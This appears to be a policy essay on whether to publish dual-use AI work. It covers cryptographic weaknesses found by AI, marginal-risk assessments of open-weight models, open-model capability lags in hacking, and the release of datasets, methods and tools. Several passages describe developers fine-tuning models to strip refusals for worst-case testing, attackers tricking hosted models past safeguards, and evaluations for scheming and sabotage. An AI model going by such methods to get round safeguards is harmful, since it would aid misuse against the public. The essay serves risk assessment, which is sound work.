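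In biology there may be no fix. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, for example. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication may be justified when researchers can develop a treatment within a reasonable time, but even a fast response can lag behind an epidemic. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine makers began work within days, yet mass vaccination in Western countries started only in December. The genome was still worth publishing because the virus was already spreading. Publishing a recipe for a new virus is much harder to justify, since attackers could start at once while defenders would face the same delay. This assessment would change if manufacturers showed that they could design, test and distribute a vaccine within weeks.

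Knowing how to build a weapon may also be useless for protecting against it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge blueprint, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Fraud exploits habits that people have good reason to keep. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and giving that up would inconvenience everyone. More recently, The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* (August 2025) reported Anthropic's warning that North Korean workers had used AI to get jobs by fraud. Employers can check applicants more carefully, but this slows hiring for honest applicants.

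Publishing a model can help people build automatic detectors for its output, but attackers can use those detectors too. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" reports that when articles written by Grover, a fake news model, were filtered through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everybody's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

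Some social systems do have a central place to install a fix, as the US government's comment website did after the fake Medicaid comments in Idaho. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned about the factors but did not measure any harm. Researchers could test this conclusion for voice fraud by comparing losses before and after the release of good voice-copying tools, and between firms with and without a rule to call back before sending money.

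### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Encryption protects most internet traffic with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the older methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves. Organisations are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised three post-quantum standards in 2024.

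AI has found weaknesses on both sides of this transition, and some could be published with little risk. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a further standard. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew the candidate the next day, as ITWeb reported. No production system was at risk, so attackers gained nothing, and the fix was to choose a different scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is in the middle of choosing new standards.

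The case that tests the factors became public on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

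#### Who else could find and use them

Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so rediscovery looks feasible for anyone with a leading model. Few groups have one now, but open-weight models trail by months in hacking, and if they trail by a similar amount in mathematics, many more people could begin searching during 2027. The interval between the two discoveries would help outsiders estimate how long the secret will last, but the companies are withholding the exact timelines. A hostile intelligence agency may also already know about the weaknesses, in which case secrecy hides them only from defenders.

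Using the weaknesses may be harder than finding them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, publication would mainly help governments that have the computing power to use the weaknesses but no model capable of finding them. US intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Ordinary criminals might gain little at first, though later research could reduce the computing power an attack needs.

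Most defenders only need to know that they should replace their cryptography and what to replace it with, not the method itself. The National Security Agency (NSA) told them this on 2 December without giving any details. Cryptographers are an exception because they want to check that the new standards are free of the weakness, and they currently have to trust the companies about this.

A warning also gives attackers a hint. The day after the NSA's announcement, Google and Mozilla said they were moving away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Outsiders can infer from such moves, rightly or wrongly, where to look for weaknesses.

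#### How fast the fix can spread

Unlike HIV, these weaknesses have a fix, but how quickly it can spread varies enormously. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reported the NSA's advice that many servers need only a change of settings, but organisations must also reissue certificates and sign their software again. Some devices raise Blaze's master-key problem again because their cryptography is in firmware or hardware that is difficult to update, and The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning about "costly hardware replacement".

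The deadlines reflect the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Google had already warned that cryptography should be ready for quantum computers by 2029, Semafor reported. US federal agencies have until 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. British guidance gives large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

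No fix, including a new encryption standard, can protect messages that attackers have already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can read it later. If someone's medical records are in such a collection, publishing a working method for breaking the encryption would only let others read them sooner.

The factors therefore support publishing the warning, but they don't settle when to publish the method. Ninety days would be far too short for hardware. Waiting until 2035 assumes that nobody else finds the weaknesses for nine years, which is hard to believe when two companies found them within months. A date in between might protect well-run websites but expose hospitals with old equipment. Choosing a date would require estimates of the time to rediscovery, the cost of an attack, and the share of important systems that will have moved off the old cryptography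 by each year. The companies may have some idea of the first two. Inventories of where organisations use the old cryptography, which the NSA is asking for, could supply the third.

#### Whether to slow the research itself

VandeHei reported that the US government asked the companies to pause this line of research, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) noted that the joint statement suggests Anthropic and OpenAI are continuing their tests.

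*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. People also trust cryptography because it has survived attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it.

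Shevlane and Dafoe's factors can't settle this, because they concern knowledge that somebody already has. The best reason for a pause is that a result that doesn't exist can't be stolen. But a pause also delays the warning, and in this case the findings led both companies to bring their own migration forward by years. The choice again depends on how long rivals would need to make the same discoveries, which is unknown. Goldwasser's position looks stronger if they would need only months, while the government's request makes more sense if they would need many years and theft is the likelier route.

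Secrecy can also cause harm. In late November, before the companies confirmed anything, rumours spread that AI had broken the internet's encryption. The rumours grew around four papers that Anthropic had shared privately and then published on 30 November. The papers were about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The main attack needs a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to the Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*. One critic blamed Anthropic for causing needless panic by keeping such a harmless result secret for weeks. But thezvi points out that people were wrong to conclude there was nothing else to worry about, because the companies also had the separate, unpublished weaknesses.

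Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the program's maker, but a mathematical problem has no maker to tell. In November, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine claimed breaks and advise on disclosure, and it reviewed Anthropic's lattice results before publication. Checking a claimed break can be slow. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that Claude took about a week to develop one of the July attacks, on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it worked.

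Chris Peikert, a member of the group, wants the laboratories to publish their failed attacks as well. A list of systems that a leading model tried and failed to break, with the effort it spent on each, would help defenders choose what to use. It would help attackers less, mostly by saving them some wasted effort. It could still reveal information, because readers would notice which systems were missing.

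## Measuring risk against what is already available

If criminals can already download a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, releasing a second model with the same ability adds little risk. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond the risk from its substitutes. A substitute is anything that gives someone much the same capability, such as a rival's model, a hacking tool or a web search.

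### The steps of an assessment

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models and applies them to two kinds of misuse. It adapts the steps from computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before choosing defences.

| Step | Searching software for flaws | Faking sexual images of real people |
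|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what? | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of celebrities or people they know |
| Existing risk: how much happens without open models? | Attackers have had automatic search tools for years | People used Photoshop, then face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences: what already limits the harm? | Defenders run the same tools, protect systems in layers and pay people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images |
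| Added risk: what do open models change? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | People with no skill can use a model tuned to depict one person |
| Ease of defence: can society adapt? | Yes, since AI also helps defenders, who know their own systems better | Hardly, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainty: what does the answer assume? | Defenders will keep their better access to the best tools | Models already released will stay in use |

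Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for that. They judged it considerable for faked images, because open image models let anyone make them without the practice it used to take.

The judgment about software was made in February 2024 and has become dated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers used the model to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Criminals can download the same model. Assessments of marginal risk go out of date as models improve, so somebody has to keep repeating them.

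Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six skipped some of the steps. The six may still be correct, but none is enough by itself to show that open models add risk. For example, a researcher may show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, even though the same information is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access alone in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Both are from early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

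The result also depends on the baseline. A developer choosing between open weights and hosted access should compare the risks of the two, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because people can sometimes get around a provider's safeguards. They also say their steps can't settle whether to release a model. The steps leave out the benefits of release, the downsides of withholding the model, and any misuse nobody has thought of yet.

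### The gpt-oss and Inkling assessments

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. That refusal rate is a poor guide to the worst case, because anyone with the weights can alter the model.

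They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, training versions of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to score as highly as possible in biology or hacking. They compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the hacking results with those of o3 only.

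The comparison with o3 also provided a fixed reference point, because OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse on the other biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. Human experts were still better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology. But Wallace and colleagues found that, on most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, without browsing.

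No version of gpt-oss did as well as o3 at hacking, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on a live system.

They concluded that the release would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. But the comparisons could be off in either direction. They altered gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals. An attacker could alter the rivals too, so this comparison overstates what gpt-oss adds. In biology, they used an internal version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what people could get from the public version by tricking it. If tricking it works only some of the time, gpt-oss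 adds more than the comparison with o3 suggests. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. Altering the rival models in the same way would remove the first error, but would also create several additional dangerous models.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, another AI company, assessed the narrower question of whether releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small would add "material incremental risk" to what existing open-weight models already pose. The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests mixed with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

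Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. Thinking Machines also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking tests on them.

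None of these tests found a material increase in risk. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open-weight models, and no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The variants trained to comply remained comparable to other open-weight models. But the post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were or how large a difference would have counted as material.

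The baseline is also easier to meet than OpenAI's. A developer that compares its model only with other open-weight models will tend to find little added risk if its model is somewhat behind the best one, even if that one is dangerous. Thinking Machines admits that staying behind the leaders isn't enough, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It expects the balance to change as its models improve, and proposes widening access to stronger ones in stages.

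### How far open models trail

When a model is ahead of every open-weight model, evaluators have to estimate how long a substitute will take to appear. They usually take a recent open-weight model, find an earlier closed model with similar scores, and count the months between the two releases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method in July 2026 to estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

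AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations than it has short tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

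The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A low price matters to an attacker who wants to try the same attack on thousands of targets. But V4-Pro also made less progress on the network attack.

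Other groups have published different lags:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and to one from December 2025 overall. The lags are about four and six months.
- Epoch AI estimated an average of four months for general ability in May 2026, and six to seven months for hacking in October.
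- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on general benchmark scores, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than they are overall, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its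 own software test, which Z.ai could not have seen.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on how much computing each model gets. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking. When the researchers let the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could handle, measured in human working time, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An evaluator who stops both models early may therefore measure a different gap from one who lets them run longer.

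The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows when a closed laboratory releases a much better model and shrinks when an open-weight developer catches up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in hacking. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those advances as quickly.

The argument over Mythos Preview shows how a small lag can mislead. Anthropic had limited access to the model. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models had closed the gap. But in July CAISI published results from a test in which models build attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, scored 21%. The restriction was therefore still keeping some capability from attackers,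 though probably less by October, when researchers were using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

These lags measure when a comparable model becomes available, not how long a particular attacker needs. The attacker still has to get the model running and plan and carry out the attack. Built-in refusals may add little delay. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Other attackers don't have to wait, because they can trick a hosted model into helping or get enough out of an older one by spending more on computing. A useful forecast would need a separate estimate for each kind of attacker.

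### When the baseline moves

Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% over what the earlier ones made possible. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, because the baseline includes all the earlier releases. But after the tenth release, the risk is about 63% higher than it was at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump.

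The marginal figure of 5% still correctly describes what one developer's decision changes. If the other nine models are coming anyway, withholding the tenth leaves the risk 55% higher instead of 63% higher, and gives up all the benefits of the release. The 63% also assumes that each model adds risk, and ten equally capable models would add much less than ten successive improvements. Defences may improve between releases, which would lower the total.

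I think this reply works for a single developer but not for a government, or for an industry agreement, whose rules cover all ten.

A regulator can fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with what was available on 1 January 2025, or it can cap the total increase in risk. To keep the total increase below 10% over ten releases, each release could add no more than about 0.96%. Current tests probably can't detect increases that small. Some of the confidence intervals in the gpt-oss study were several percentage points wide, and nobody knows how much risk a point on a benchmark represents.

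OpenAI's High level is a ceiling of this kind, because it doesn't change when a rival releases a stronger model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting such limits lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't monitor users or restrict access after releasing the weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, wrote the framework together.

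As a fixed baseline ages, more of the risk measured against it comes from models that are already released, and withholding the new model won't remove that risk. A government deciding whether the total risk is acceptable needs to know how much it has risen since a fixed date, while a developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know how much risk that model adds beyond today's substitutes. Nobody has measured how much the total has risen. Researchers could start by testing the best open-weight model from each year on the same new attack tasks, with the same budget.

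### Who gains the ability

A 5% rise in risk could mean that experienced attackers do slightly better, or that people who previously couldn't attack now can. The two cases call for different defences, but an average benchmark score doesn't distinguish them.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to describe their assumed attacker before they begin testing. The description covers six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang compares this to medical trials, where researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance. A developer that has written down "one chemistry graduate with $5,000 and six months" can't later dismiss a bad result by saying only a government could have achieved it.

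The gpt-oss study specified a rich, skilled attacker. This makes sense for finding the worst case, since a poorer attacker would presumably get less out of the model. But a rich attacker has better alternatives to the model. Someone with $500 might achieve less with gpt-oss and still gain more from it, because they could do so little without it. Marginal risk can therefore be highest for attackers far from the worst case.

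Comparing models' scores can miss the risk added by a model that needs less hardware. Kimi K3 needs a costly cluster, with 64 or more AI chips in Mozilla's suggested set-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A compressed version of Inkling-Small fits on a single high-end chip. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. If somebody released a one-chip model as good at hacking as Kimi K3, a comparison of scores would show no added risk, even though many more people could run such a model privately.

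Thinking Machines argued that Inkling doesn't meaningfully broaden access to dangerous abilities, because models at least as strong are already available to download. That argument is weaker if few people can run the stronger models, but most people don't need to own the hardware, because they can rent it or pay a hosting company. At AISI's prices, even a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs less than $50. A hosting company can notice suspicious customers and cut them off, so private hardware matters most to attackers who need secrecy.

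Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because running and adapting these models takes so much computing power and skill. To test this, researchers could recruit people who fit a written profile, give half of them the new model, and give the other half the best substitutes such people could afford and operate. Both groups would then attempt the same harmless version of an attack. If the new model helped experts but not beginners, Tse and colleagues would be right about that model.

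### Why withholding usually means delay

A withheld capability would eventually spread even if no developer ever released model weights, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a model of a given ability costs less to train each year, so more groups can afford one. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. The biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first and stay ahead, and others reach the same capabilities later.

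The fall in cost can be very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. For language models, Pilz and colleagues mention the company Mosaic, which claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years later. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, the wait for a group with a fixed budget would be

years = 2 × log₁₀(C / B)

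where C is what the model costs to train today and B is the group's budget. For a model that costs $100 million, a company with $10 million would wait two years, and a group with $1 million would wait four. An individual with $10,000 would wait eight. The rate is a rough guess from one company's claim, and skill and data also limit who can train a model. Researchers could check it by recording each year the cheapest training run that reaches a fixed score in hacking or biology.

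These waits are far longer than the three to seven months by which open-weight models trail, because Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that people can use only models they have trained themselves. That assumption no longer holds after one open release, since a well-funded developer has paid for the training and everyone else can use the result. The time a laboratory gains by withholding a model therefore depends mostly on how soon another developer matches it and publishes the weights. If all the developers able to do so withheld their weights, small groups might have to wait years.

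Pilz and colleagues want governments and developers to use the delay to prepare. They suggest that leading laboratories tell governments about dangerous capabilities early, and that governments control access to the other things attackers would need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders may also have a stronger model than the attackers by the time a dangerous capability spreads, because of the performance effect.

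Having a stronger model isn't always enough to defend against weaker ones. Once further improvement at a task makes no practical difference, the leaders lose their advantage as others catch up. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. For hacking, researchers could test the defenders' advantage by having the best closed model protect a network against an open-weight model released a year later. If the defence held, a year's delay would be very valuable.

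## Datasets, methods, code and safety tools

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide whether to publish the other artifacts it produced. In the summary of the GPT-3 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranked artifacts by the harm their publication could do, from most to least: algorithmic insights, training data, trained models, software tools and training code.

The ranking makes sense if the main worry is who builds the next model, because a better training method improves every model trained with it, while releasing weights provides only one. Someone more worried about misuse over the next year would probably put weights first, because a criminal can use them immediately but has little use for a paper about training.

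### Methods

A method costs almost nothing to copy, but using it takes chips and engineers, so publication most helps groups that already have both. DeepMind's 2022 formula for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text cut the compute needed to train a GPT-3 equivalent by about two thirds. If training costs fall tenfold every two years, a threefold saving equals 2 × log₁₀(3) years of that decline, or about eleven months. A group with a fixed budget and no access to the formula would have to wait that long for other savings to make up the difference. The wait would be shorter if another laboratory found and published the formula.

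Cottier's three proposals for methods were that leading developers talk privately about the risks of disclosing important insights, evaluate the likely effects of a paper before publishing it, and spend more on security. The evaluation would look for information hazards, meaning true information that can do harm when it spreads. He guessed that the private talks had a 20% chance, with a 90% range of 1 to 50%, of leading the top developers to publish one fewer insight a year as important as DeepMind's formula. He thought the proposals for methods and datasets were "probably worth doing", but that a little more research could easily change his mind, so he recommended studying them further before anyone acted.

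He suggested interviewing laboratories' current and former policy staff to find out how reliably laboratories judge a paper's hazards, and whether that judgment ever changes what they publish. Some evidence suggests that laboratories can at least delay publication. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, apparently in part to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays slowed diffusion significantly but did not estimate by how much.

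Laboratories now sometimes announce a result but withhold part of the explanation, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they found. AI has made withholding less reliable. In late 2026 a group of physicists released the computer-checkable code of an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, but withheld a 1,147-page document explaining it. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents and were publishing them, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post sharply critical of OpenAI's publicity for the proof.

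This was an easy case for the agents because the code already contained every logical step. A laboratory that publishes only a benchmark score reveals much less, though GPT-3's scores were enough for Google and DeepMind to learn that scale worked. Researchers could measure how well partial secrecy works by deleting key details from published papers and recording how many of those details AI agents can restore, and at what cost.

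### Datasets

A dataset lets its recipient train or fine-tune a model if they can pay for the compute. Cottier estimated that producing GPT-3's unprocessed training text cost about $660,000, and that the compute for developing a GPT-3-like model cost about 31 times as much. A large laboratory can therefore easily replace web text, so withholding it mostly slows small groups. But a rival can't collect expert judgments or laboratory measurements from the web, and may have to repeat the work that produced them.

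Cottier wanted developers and data curators to stop publishing large new datasets and consider structured access instead, where the owner keeps the data but lets others train models on it. He believed this proposal was new, and thought structured access was worth setting up early in case data became scarcer and therefore easier to control.

A user might send training code to the owner's servers and get back a trained model. Related tools already exist for research on private data. OpenMined's *Feedback on the draft Delegated Regulation on data access*, written about European rules for researchers who study online platforms, describes several ways to get answers from data without seeing it, including secure enclaves (sealed areas of a computer) and federated learning (training a model across several places without gathering the data in one place).

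Training a model is a harder case than answering a question about the data. An average or a count reveals little about any single record, but a large model can memorise passages of its training data, so an owner who hands over the weights may also hand over some of the data. Developers also read their data to find out why a model misbehaves, and they couldn't do that here.

A pilot could test whether the arrangement works and whether users would put up with it. Two equally skilled teams would train the same model, one with its own copy of the data and one through the owner's servers, and the organisers would compare the time, cost and quality. The pilot wouldn't show whether dataset producers would agree to take part. Cottier wondered whether somebody would have to pay them, and whether companies that label data would vet their customers. Answering those questions would take interviews and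 perhaps real offers of money.

#### Biological data and design tools

Controlled access has more to offer in biology, where misuse could do far more damage and defenders may have no quick fix. Some design tools also need little computing power. The drug-discovery program that was reversed to list 40,000 toxins ran on an old laptop, so restricting chips could not have stopped it. A person with such a list would still need materials, a laboratory and the skill to make any of the toxins.

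Most biological data is harmless, so access tiers require a way to identify the small part that isn't. How much the data improves a model's ability to predict or design dangerous properties would be a better criterion than the name of the organism. A dangerous virus's genome may have been public for years, while new measurements of which mutations help a virus spread or escape immunity could give a model information that attackers can't get elsewhere. A similar criterion could work for design tools, taking into account how much skill the user needs.

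The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, wants the government to fund biological datasets made for AI. Scientists at universities and companies would request measurements from certified automated laboratories, and the results would go into a public database with biosecurity, cybersecurity and privacy measures. Those measures can protect the database but can't control what people do with copies of the data, so biosecurity review would have to happen before the data is published, ideally when a scientist requests the measurements.

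Restrictions also burden researchers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy* reports objections to tighter US rules on sharing human data, including brain scans. Mariam Aly, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the proposal answered "a problem that doesn't exist", since researchers already remove names and faces from the scans. The article also describes a narrower approach, which would control access to sensitive material such as questionnaire answers and signs of rare diseases. The dispute is about privacy, where the worst outcome is much milder than a pandemic, so it doesn't count against strict control of the most dangerous pathogen data. But it suggests that a rule covering all data would lose the support of the scientists who have to follow it.

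For pathogen data, figures are missing on how long access approval takes, how many projects researchers abandon because of it, and how much worse a model performs on dangerous tasks without the restricted data. If a model trained only on open data did nearly as well on those tasks, the restriction would burden researchers while adding little protection.

### Code and what it finds

Training code came last in Cottier's ranking, and in the GPT-3 cases its absence delayed small groups more than large ones. Lacking a tool can delay large groups more if the tool is useful only with a very strong model. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes how an internal Anthropic model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checkable code in eleven days, a job the company had expected to take years. After several failed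 attempts, Anthropic succeeded by giving Claude Prove2Me, an open-source tool built by outside collaborators that helps AI agents choose the next step in a long project. Few of the people who could use the tool had a model that strong.

Anthropic selectively shares some of its tools for finding software flaws, which attackers could also use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) reports that the company offered qualifying security teams the tools it had used with Claude Mythos Preview, including a framework for automatic scanning and a program that identifies and ranks likely targets of attack. The ranking that defenders need to decide what to repair first could also help attackers decide where to start.

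A company can also keep such a tool and share only what it finds. Anthropic's OSS Scanner runs the company's strongest models over important open-source software and sends the findings to its maintainers, who need time to read them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, which found that Anthropic's public ledger contained 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws in early November and that 217 of them, or about 4%, had a public fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones. The share of fixed flaws should rise as maintainers catch up, but for now maintainers' lack of time limits the benefit more than the number of findings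 does.

Even so, Anthropic is about to give them less time. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so a long delay no longer keeps it secret. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the standards behind internet protocols, and it tries to include a patch with each report. Whether 30 days is better than 90 depends on how often attackers find a reported flaw between day 30 and day 90. Anthropic says rediscovery is becoming more common, but the rate among attackers is much harder to observe.

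Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a ledger of hashes, which lets the company show that it has a finding without revealing it before the flaw is public. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Changing one letter of a report changes its hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a detailed report from a good hash. When Anthropic later publishes the report, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company wrote that exact text earlier. This proves when Anthropic committed to the report, but not that the flaw is real.

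### Tests of what a model can do

A published test lets other people repeat a measurement, find wrong answers in the key and compare new models with old ones. But later models may also learn the published questions during training.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured this problem with a test built from 21 old software bugs. The model received the source code without the fix and had to produce an input that triggered the bug. Separately, the researchers asked each model what it remembered about the bugs without showing it any code, and included some invented bugs to catch false memories. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed after that.

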